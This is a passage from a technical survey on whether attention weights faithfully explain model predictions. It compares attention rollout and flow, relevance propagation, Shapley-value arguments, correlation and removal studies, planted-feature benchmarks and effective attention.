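Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the network as a system of pipes. Each entry of $A$ is the capacity of a pipe between two positions in neighbouring layers, and a token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the chosen position in the top layer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example with two tokens, the top position's own token can send 0.75 along one path and 0.25 along the other, for a score of 1. The other token can send only 0.25 along each of its two paths, for a score of 0.5. The method calculates each score separately, so the scores don't have to sum to 1.

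To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word, ranked the tokens by the effect on the probability of the correct answer, and compared this ranking with the summary token's attention. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

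| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are both much better than raw weights. But raw weights from the first layer, where no mixing has happened yet, do almost as well as rollout through all six layers. Rollout and flow helped little on a harder task, classifying the sentiment of sentences with DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

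Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, compared the methods on five text classification datasets. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability, so higher is better. Their version of flow always has a single solution, for reasons explained below. The method in the last row multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero.

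| | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow with gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, so tracing the weights through the layers does not guarantee a better ranking. Flow did better than raw attention on four, and on three of those, adding gradients gave a larger improvement.

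In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both methods towards the first tokens. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extended flow to such models with a correction for position. The first token still had the largest flow in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, whatever the input. We would expect this if the first token is an attention sink, because flow treats the sink's large weight as a large capacity even when its value vector is close to zero.

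### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and parameters $w_{ij}$, the relevance $R_j$ of each output goes back to the inputs in proportion to what they added to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

LRP is meant to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. In the toy classifier, if we treat the attention weights as constants, LRP assigns each word exactly the amount it adds to $o_1$, such as −2.66 for "dull". Unlike rollout, LRP takes the value vectors and their signs into account.

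Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) combined LRP with gradients in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their method computes a relevance score for each attention head in each layer, combines it with the gradient for the class being explained, discards negative contributions and aggregates over the layers. Unlike those of raw attention and rollout, its results differ between classes. The method beat raw attention on all five datasets in Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's masking test. But discarding negative contributions also discards evidence against the class, such as "film" in a negative review.

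#### The attention weights as causes

An attention layer multiplies weights by values, so LRP needs a rule for dividing the relevance between them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) holds the weights constant and passes all the relevance through the values. This leaves out whatever determined the weights. In the switch model from earlier, $x_3$ would get a relevance of zero, even though it determines whether the output equals $x_1$ or $x_2$.

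Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead give half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. The weights' half then goes back through the softmax to the scores $z_i$ that produced them:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{\alpha_i} - \alpha_i \sum_m R_{\alpha_m}\Big),$$

and from there to the queries and keys. So the switch can get some credit, but the amount depends on how decisive it is. Suppose $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so that the output is 0.8. The weights receive 0.4 of this, and the scores receive about 0.2. If the weights are very close to 1 and 0, the bracket is almost zero and the switch gets almost nothing, although flipping it would reverse the output. The rule relies on small changes in the scores, which have little effect when the softmax has already settled on one input.

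Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors also makes the result depend on how the multiplications are grouped, as You and colleagues demonstrate with $x_1x_2x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

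You et al. then compared the two rules in BERT on two sentiment datasets. Holding the weights constant agreed better with leave-one-out, especially when they applied it in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete the highest-ranked inputs step by step. Achtibat et al. found it more faithful than other methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and image transformers. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether we want to know the effect of deleting one token or many.

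*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to compute the relevance of each token. Versions of LRP differ in how much of the network they cover. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers propagated relevance only through the attention blocks, not the feed-forward ones. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions also overlook the positional encoding, the part of the input that tells the model where each token is, so relevance that belongs to word order is lost and the total no longer stays the same.

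### Attention weights and Shapley values

Only Shapley values divide a payoff among players in a way that meets certain fairness conditions, such as giving equal shares to two players who always add the same amount. Attention weights would meet these conditions if they were Shapley values, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that they cannot be unless all tokens receive equal attention.

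Suppose tokens A and B each attend to both tokens, giving A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2.

1. Shapley values add up to the total payoff. If attention is what the players receive, the payoff must be the sum of all the attention weights, which is 2 here.
2. A token's value must be all the attention it receives. This is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B.
3. The weights that each token gives out sum to 1. When a token is absent, softmax divides its share among those that remain. A alone therefore has a payoff of 1, as does B alone, and together they have 2.
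4. Each token adds exactly 1 in either order, so both Shapley values are 1. This contradicts the 1.6 and 0.4.

A token in the input layer receives attention but gives none, so by the same reasoning it adds nothing and its Shapley value is 0. But at least one input token receives attention, which is again a contradiction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that the proof extends easily to attention rollout.

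They state the result for every possible game, but the proof depends on step 3, where the weights change when a token is absent. If the weights stay fixed, there is a simple counterexample. Let the payoff of a group of tokens be the sum of their weights in the full text. Each token then adds its own weight in every order, so its weight is its Shapley value. Any list of numbers can be turned into Shapley values this way, so the match is meaningful only if the payoff is related to the prediction, and this payoff is computed from the weights alone.

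### Which game attention flows belong to

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that attention flows are Shapley values, as long as the players are all positions in the same layer. They calculate the maximum flow through the whole network once and define a group's payoff as the part of this flow that passes through its members. Positions in the same layer have no connections between them, so blocking one removes its own flow and leaves the others' unchanged. A position therefore adds the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which positions join the group, and this amount is its Shapley value.

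Metzger and colleagues object that positions in one layer can still share the same limited capacity further on. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. If we recalculate the flow for each group of tokens, the total is 0.5 with either token alone and still 0.5 with both, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. But a single calculation for the whole network may assign all 0.5 to one token and nothing to the other, although the two are interchangeable.

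The problem, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out, is that many different flows can reach the same maximum. They built the network in two equivalent ways, one with all the pipes reversed, and got different token scores for every sentence they tried. To fix this, they add a penalty that grows as the flow through a pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity, which leaves exactly one best solution. The resulting flows are the Shapley values of a game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' flows. Metzger and colleagues calculate a separate maximum flow for each token, also define the payoff as the sum, and acknowledge that the result is then "trivially" a Shapley value. Like the counterexample above, both games define the payoff by adding up the scores it is supposed to justify.

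All these games divide attention flow among the tokens, but an explanation of a prediction has to divide the model's output. Sarpong and Commey write that the payoff function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method, and the payoff in these games leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves say that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct.

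In an example from Metzger and colleagues, a sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer" a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding a smiley lowered this to 0.10 and raised the probability of "positive" from 0.01 to 0.59. Although the smiley changed the prediction this much, attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and assigned little to the smiley. Some individual heads put all their flow on the smiley, but averaging over heads hid this.

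### Attention inside a Shapley game

Eggen and colleagues accept that attention weights are not themselves Shapley values of the prediction, and use them to build a cheaper game instead. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers and heads. This gives a table $M$ with one entry for each pair of tokens. In one game, the payoff of a group $S$ is

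$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} M_{\text{summary},\,i},$$

the summary token's entries for the members of $S$. In another, it is the sum of the entries between members of the group, so a token's value depends on which others are present. A third takes the larger of the two entries for each pair. All of this needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas ordinary Shapley values require many runs on masked inputs. Eggen and colleagues state plainly that the values are faithful to the substitute game, and to the model only as far as the substitute resembles it.

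They tested the methods on BERT classifiers. The table gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

| | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Summary token, weights only | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Summary token, weights × gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Pairs of tokens, weights × gradients | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

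The summary token's game with gradients is competitive with SHAP here, though SHAP had better sufficiency on IMDb and AG News. The payoff in this game is a sum of entries of $M$, and Eggen and colleagues point out that its Shapley values are those same entries, up to scale. The Shapley calculation therefore can't explain the good result, and the game that accounts for pairs scored lower. The improvement over attention weights alone comes from the gradients, as it did for attention flow.

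The winning game also does not undo the mixing. It assigns the weight on a position to the token at that position in all twelve layers, even those where Brunner and colleagues found that the token accounts for little more than a tenth of the hidden state. For ranking words in these classifiers, leaving out the gradients seems to do more harm than ignoring the mixing.

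## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

If attention weights measure importance, they should roughly agree with other measures of it, and removing an input with a large weight should change the prediction. Two studies from 2019 tested these expectations, mainly on text classifiers with recurrent encoders.

### Rank correlations with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained attention models on three kinds of task. On seven datasets, the models chose between two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or posts about hockey and baseball. On four, they answered questions about a text, and on one, they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranged from 8 words to about 2,200 across the datasets.

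Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. For comparison, they also used an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so that no hidden state contains information from another word. For each text they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. For a text of $n$ words without ties,

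$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A value of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

In the toy classifier, attention ranks the words as "dull", "film", "was". Signed leave-one-out scores rank them as "dull", "was", "film". Two of the three word pairs are in the same order, so $\tau$ is 1/3. Jain and Wallace ignored the signs of both measures. Without signs, the two rankings of the toy review are identical, so their $\tau$ doesn't drop because attention weights don't show which words count against a prediction.

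The table gives average correlations with attention weights for some of the datasets. Where there are two numbers, they are the lowest and highest class averages.

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
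| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Across datasets, the correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the averaging encoder. Correlations with leave-one-out were also higher with the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average. The correlation was statistically significant in every hospital note, but these notes are so long that even a weak correlation is significant.

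Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the difference by mixing words into one another's hidden states. The formulas for the averaging encoder support this. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state of word $t$, $c$ the weighted average of all the hidden states, and $\theta$ the parameters of the last layer. If we ignore constant terms, the gradient they measured is proportional to $\alpha_t\,|\theta \cdot h_t|$, and deleting word $t$ changes the score before the final non-linear step by

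$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\;\theta\cdot(c - h_t).$$

Both expressions contain $\alpha_t$ as a factor, so some agreement is built in. With a recurrent encoder, changing word $t$ also changes the hidden states at other positions, and those changes affect the output through the weights on those positions. The weight $\alpha_t$ then accounts for only part of the word's effect.

The averaging encoder did about as well as the recurrent one at classification, so the closer agreement came with little loss in performance there. But it was much worse at answering questions, and the highest correlation in the table comes from one of the question-answering tasks.

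### Removing hidden states

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance. They did not examine which words those states contain information about. They set a hidden state's weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and reran the rest of the model.

Serrano and Smith's models predicted the topic of a question or the rating in a review, choosing among five or ten classes. Some models computed attention over all the words of the text, while others first combined the words of each sentence and then computed attention over the sentences. In both designs, Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer.

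Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item. In most of the exceptions, the two items had similar weights. But in many pairs, removing either item had almost the same effect even though their weights differed by 0.4.

The effect on the predicted class was smaller still. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of cases kept the same class whether the top sentence or a random one was removed. In about 8% to 12% of cases, only removing the top sentence changed the class, and in less than 3%, only removing the random one did. The top sentence therefore mattered more often than a random one, but removing it seldom changed the prediction, even though these texts usually had ten sentences or fewer.

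Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, the class should change after few removals. They compared four orders of removal: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient.

Attention usually did better than the random order but worse than gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for over half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did as well as gradients or better, which fits the contrast Jain and Wallace found. The product of weight and gradient often did best.

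### Redundant evidence

To see why a model's prediction might not change when its most heavily weighted sentence is removed, suppose a review has four sentences, each with a hidden state that is a single number. The model predicts "negative" when the weighted average of these numbers is below zero.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −3 |
| Second | 0.2 | −3 |
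| Third | 0.2 | −3 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 2 |

The average is −2.5. It rises to −2 without the first sentence and to −1.33 without the first two. The prediction changes only when all three complaints are removed. Attention still ranks the sentences well here, because removing any smaller set would not have changed the prediction. Serrano and Smith similarly explain that a question about sports may contain several sentences that would each be enough to identify the topic.

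The high share of unchanged predictions is therefore weak evidence against attention weights as a measure of importance, but it does count against reading a heat map as a list of inputs the model needed.

Redundancy can't explain why gradients found smaller sets than attention did, because the gradient order shows that a smaller set existed in each of those cases. A second example shows how attention can miss the smaller set. Three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and hidden states of 1, −4 and −1, for a weighted average of −0.9. The attention order starts by removing the first sentence, which was evidence against "negative", so the average falls to −2.8. Removing the second sentence next leaves −1, which is still negative. The gradient order starts by removing the second sentence, which raises the average to 0.43.

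Gradients have an advantage in this comparison because they depend on the class whose prediction is being overturned, while attention weights are the same for every class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone could define importance as influence towards any class. But the advantage is legitimate when the question is why the model chose this class, as it usually is.

Many predictions changed only after a large share of the items were removed, whatever the order of removal. The effect was strongest in recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words. Predictions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder could mix each word only with its close neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. The recurrent encoder seems to spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states, so these states can be redundant even if the text contains the evidence only once.

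### Noise from unimportant words

Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words equally, including pairs of words that hardly matter. Suppose two methods agree on the five most important words of a 100-word text, in the same order, and rank the other 95 at random. The 10 pairs among the top five agree, as do the 475 pairs of a top word and another word. Agreements and disagreements among the remaining 4,465 pairs cancel out on average, so $\tau$ is about 485/4,950, or 0.10. So $\tau$ can be this low even when two methods fully agree on the words a reader would look at.

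Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but replied that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. Except on SNLI, those two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, with correlations more than 0.2 higher on average. The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a change in a word, so they may agree even on the order of unimportant words.

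Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided the problem by testing only the most influential word. Their models predicted what one person or group in a sentence feels about another, or whether one event is good or bad for another. They masked words one at a time to find the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, from highest to lowest attention weight, before reaching that word, and added up the attention on the words ranked above it.

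On one of the tasks tested, ordinary attention did not focus on the words the model relied on. Attention trained to match words human annotators had marked did better. Noise among unimportant words therefore can't explain all of the disagreement.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) reported a more favourable result in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They used most of Jain and Wallace's datasets and a version of $\tau$ that penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily. They also measured importance differently. For each attention rank, they pooled the hidden states with that rank from all the texts and estimated their mutual information with the model's output, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the output.

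With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, the type used in the 2014 translation network, hidden states with higher attention ranks consistently tended to carry more information. Other combinations of encoder and attention were less reliable, and nearly equal weights did not rank the states reliably with any combination. These results support using attention to find informative hidden states, but they are averages over many texts, so the state with the largest weight may not be the most informative one in the review a user is looking at. Some of a state's information about the output can also come from another word.

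### Is there a right answer to agree with?

Low agreement counts against attention weights only if the other measures are good. Jain and Wallace did not regard gradients and leave-one-out as ground truth, but argued that poor agreement with several such measures should still worry practitioners. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked how well the other measures agree with one another.

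They compared five newer methods: LIME, integrated gradients, two approximations of Shapley values, and DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing the network's internal values with those for a reference input. They tested these methods on a bidirectional LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout to trace attention back to the words. The table gives the average $\tau$ over five datasets, excluding pairs of methods that share most of their calculation.

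| | Bidirectional LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the recurrent model, attention agrees with the other methods less than they agree with one another, as in the 2019 results. In DistilBERT, the other methods agree with one another even less than they do with attention. The two approximations of Shapley values are supposed to estimate the same quantity, but their correlations in DistilBERT were only 0.04 to 0.18. If agreement were the test of correctness, at most one of these methods could be close to correct for DistilBERT, and the test could not identify which one.

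Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to judge explanations unless they know the true ranking, because several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no fact about which word is more important. Their longer study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), shows DistilBERT heat maps that highlight roughly the same words of a film review, although the average $\tau$ between them is 0.01.

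Later work supports the view that methods can differ without being wrong. For a neural network that plans delivery routes, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports that three gradient-based methods did almost equally well in deletion tests but highlighted different inputs. *Null importance* (2026) traces some disagreements to different ideas of what makes a feature irrelevant. Suppose a model uses a patient's blood pressure but does not use a second, noisier reading of it. Changing the second reading does not change the output, so in that sense it is irrelevant. But it still correlates with the output, so a measure based on correlation gives it a high score. The paper computes its scores from the true function behind the data, so training errors can't explain the differences.

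The standard methods also correlate only modestly with causal effects inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) directly changed 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the features' SHAP scores. SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects in a linear setting and 0.28 with a small neural network. Its scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. The study tested internal features rather than words, so the figures don't apply directly to heat maps of text, but they are a reason not to treat SHAP as the standard that attention must meet.

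In 2021, Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests. In 2022, they recommended trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task, possibly along with such tests. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, matching human intuition makes an explanation plausible but doesn't make it faithful, so the 2021 advice is better for someone who wants to know what the model used.

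### Inputs that the model has never seen

Removal tests measure the change in the prediction directly, so they don't need another method to compare against. But the prediction may change only because an input with something missing is unlike the training data.

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts. During training, Zhong and colleagues replaced 6% of the words at random with a marker for unknown words, then used the same marker to mask words in the test. An input with a single word masked is then much like those in training, though one with half its text masked would not be.

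Serrano and Smith avoided creating strange texts by leaving the words in place and removing hidden states instead. They rescaled the remaining weights because the weighted sum would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. After rescaling, the result is still an average of hidden states from a real text. But the encoder computed those states with every word present, so removing the state for "dull" doesn't remove the information about "dull" that the encoder has already copied into neighbouring states. Removing a hidden state therefore measures only what the attention layer took from that position, whereas deleting a word measures the word's effect, possibly mixed with the effect of an odd input.

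A third approach is to remove the top-ranked features from all the training data and train a new model. Hooker and colleagues proposed this test in 2019 and found that gradient-based rankings did no better than random ones. The new model is trained on incomplete inputs, so the test inputs no longer differ from its training data. But *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is also a different model from the original. Suppose the original model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ would have worked just as well. A ranking that puts $x_1$ first is correct, but the test rejects it because the new model learns to use $x_2$ and performs just as well without $x_1$.

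The main result of Serrano and Smith holds up fairly well against these objections. They compared attention and gradients on the same models using the same kind of removal, and any oddity in the averages affected both orders. The smaller sets found using gradients are also facts about the model, whether or not gradients are a good measure in general. Jain and Wallace's correlations are weaker evidence. They show that agreement depends heavily on the encoder, but a $\tau$ of 0.3 alone doesn't show whether the low agreement comes from attention, the other measure or the choice of statistic.

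### Words of known importance

Researchers can avoid the dispute by building a dataset in which only certain features can predict the label. A model that predicts well must then be using those features, so the right explanation is known in advance.

Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 beer reviews to test whether attention highlights words that a model must rely on. They assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original text could predict them. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A bidirectional LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which is possible only by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention in the first run, hardly more than if the model had spread its weights evenly. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average.

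In a second experiment, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label and those in the other half did not. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 percentage points. One run produced a heat map that highlighted exactly the right words, and others with equally high accuracy did not. When the informative articles came second, the uninformative ones in the first half received about as much attention as they did.

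The recurrent encoder's mixing of information across positions probably explains much of this. Every article in a review of the first kind carries the same signal, and the encoder can copy it to any position, so the attention layer can find it almost anywhere. The weights may accurately describe which hidden states the model averaged, but a user who reads them as weights on words would miss the articles, which were the only words that mattered.

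Other methods also performed poorly when Zhou and colleagues planted clues, such as a watermark or a change in brightness, in photographs of birds. SHAP, the best of them, placed an average of 69% of its scores in the changed region, which covered 40% of the picture, although the model's high accuracy depended almost entirely on that region.

### Transformers and tables with planted columns

Attention has done much better in recent tests on tables. The second version of TabPFN, the foundation model for tables mentioned earlier, has attention between columns as well as rows. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) extended this version to tables with tens of thousands of columns. They scored each column by averaging the attention from the label to that column over all samples, heads and layers.

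They then generated datasets with only 50 rows and between 200 and 5,000 columns, of which 3, 5 or 7 were informative. For a dataset with k informative columns, they counted how many of those ranked in the top k. Attention recovered them about as well as a random forest's importance scores did. So even the crude average over heads and layers, which ignores value vectors, was good enough here to pick out the informative columns.

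Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, also found that attention agreed with another measure when they tested TabPFN on a table with two informative columns and six random ones. Attention in the last layer fell mainly on the two informative columns. SHAP also ranked these two far above the rest, and both methods put the same one first. When Hu and Ghelichi widened the table to 512 columns, the two stayed at the top of the attention ranking. Their combined share of the attention can shrink as a table gets wider, because each uninformative column takes a little, so their rank is more informative than the size of their weights.

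These tests were easier than the beer reviews in one respect, because the useless columns were independent of the useful ones and there were no copies. Real tables have many columns with similar information. In another test, Hu and Ghelichi added up to 128 columns derived from the two informative ones. The predictions stayed accurate, but attention was not split equally between the original two alone. This isn't necessarily an error, since a model may well use a derived column, but it means that no single ranking of the columns is correct.

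Kolberg and colleagues also looked up the ten highest-ranked genes for several cancers. For breast cancer, published research directly linked nine of the ten to the disease, but for low-grade glioma, a brain tumour, it linked only one. Such links make the ranking plausible but do not show that the model relied on those genes. Kolberg and colleagues advise caution in applying the method to real biomedical data. Chaszczewicz similarly warns that success on data with a known answer may not carry over to other data.

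*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) tests each method by feeding its scores into the attention of a smaller student model and measuring how much better the student then reproduces the original model's translations. Attention weights and value zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and records the effect, helped most. They improved the student by 20 to 30 points on BLEU, a score for the overlap between two translations. Gradient-based methods helped less, and an approximation of SHAP helped least. But because the student receives the scores through its attention layers, it may be better able to use scores that came from attention. The result shows that attention weights contain useful information about the translation, but not that they rank single words by their effect.

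Agreement also depends on how researchers combine the weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats each attention head's weights in a language model as a separate input and learns how much each head should count when predicting the effect of removing part of the text. The learned combination was about as accurate as methods that need much more computation. Unlike the simple average, it can give little influence to heads whose weights don't help predict the effect of a removal.

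Finally, the size of an attention weight can be unreliable even when the weight falls on the right feature. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) generated artificial spectra, each with three peaks of random height, position and width. The attention weights located the peaks correctly, but their size did not correlate with peak height, whereas absolute Shapley values increased in proportion to it.

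## What follows if different attention weights give the same prediction?

If every hidden state in a text were the same vector, any attention weights would give the same weighted average, because the weights add up to 1. A heat map of the weights might highlight one word, but moving all the weight to another word would not change the prediction. Real hidden states differ, but very different weights can still give the same prediction.

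The toy classifier's prediction depends only on $o_1 = 2\alpha_{\text{film}} - 4\alpha_{\text{dull}}$, which is −2.17. Some other attention weights give the same $o_1$ and therefore the same prediction.

| | film | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| No weight on "film" | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| No weight on "was" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

All three rows, and any mixture of them, give "negative" a probability of 0.90. The weight on "was" can be anything from 0 to 0.46, so its exact size explains little. But "dull" has the largest weight in every case.

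The longer a text is, the more ways its attention weights can vary without changing the prediction. The average film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words and therefore 179 weights. These must sum to 1 and produce one particular score, which leaves 177 dimensions in which they can vary.

### The null space

An attention head in a transformer outputs a vector, which is harder to reproduce with different weights than a single score. Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can still produce the same vector if the text is long enough. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' transformed value vectors, so that the weights $\alpha$ produce the output $\alpha T$. A change $x$ in the weights leaves the output the same if $xT = 0$, and these changes form the null space of $T$.

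BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so at most 64 rows of $T$ can be independent. For $n$ tokens, the null space has at least $n - 64$ dimensions, or $n - 65$ if the new weights must still sum to 1. For a text of 128 tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output. The new weights also can't be negative, but softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. The proof doesn't guarantee that a large change is possible. When one token has nearly all the weight, the other weights can fall only slightly before they reach zero.

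Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that lies in the null space. What remains is the effective attention:

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha - \operatorname{proj}_{\text{null}}(\alpha).$$

In the toy classifier, the value vectors have two entries and there are three words, so the null space has one dimension. Adding 2 to the weight of "film", −0.5 to "was" and 1 to "dull" leaves both entries of the output unchanged. Attention weights must sum to 1 and these changes don't sum to zero, so the full output vector determines the toy weights, even though the prediction doesn't. The effective weights, −0.18 for "film", 0.20 for "was" and 0.45 for "dull", give the same output as the original weights, but they don't sum to 1 and one is negative.

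The negative weight is a reason not to read effective attention as each word's contribution. With a weight of −0.18, "film" would lower $o_1$ by 0.36 and make the review look more negative, but in the actual model it raises $o_1$ by 0.49. Effective attention is the set of weights that gives the same output with the smallest sum of squares, so it need not match how the model used each word.

Effective attention can still expose weights that have no effect. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that raw and effective attention were identical for texts under 64 tokens and became less correlated as texts grew longer. The separator's large raw weights in the middle layers mostly disappeared in effective attention. Sun and Marasović checked this on five text tasks in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021). On one task, vertical stripes, which usually indicate attention to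 the special markers, made up 27.9% of the raw attention maps and 11.5% of the effective ones. In most tasks, weight in the last layer moved from the separator and punctuation to nouns, pronouns and verbs. The marker that opens the text kept its weight, although Brunner and colleagues had seen that weight vanish in a single example. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, which keeps the weights non-negative and makes them sum to 1.

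#### Could the head have produced the alternative?

In their proof, Brunner and colleagues take the value vectors as given and work out which weights would produce the same output, without checking whether any queries and keys could produce those weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) add this requirement in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. If each key has 64 entries, the table of scores between all pairs of tokens can have at most 64 independent rows.

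Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights for each. Every alternative would have needed a score table with more than 64 independent rows, which the head cannot produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the earlier proof suggests, though still not unique in general. However, they tested only a random sample of alternatives, which could easily miss a few that the head can produce.

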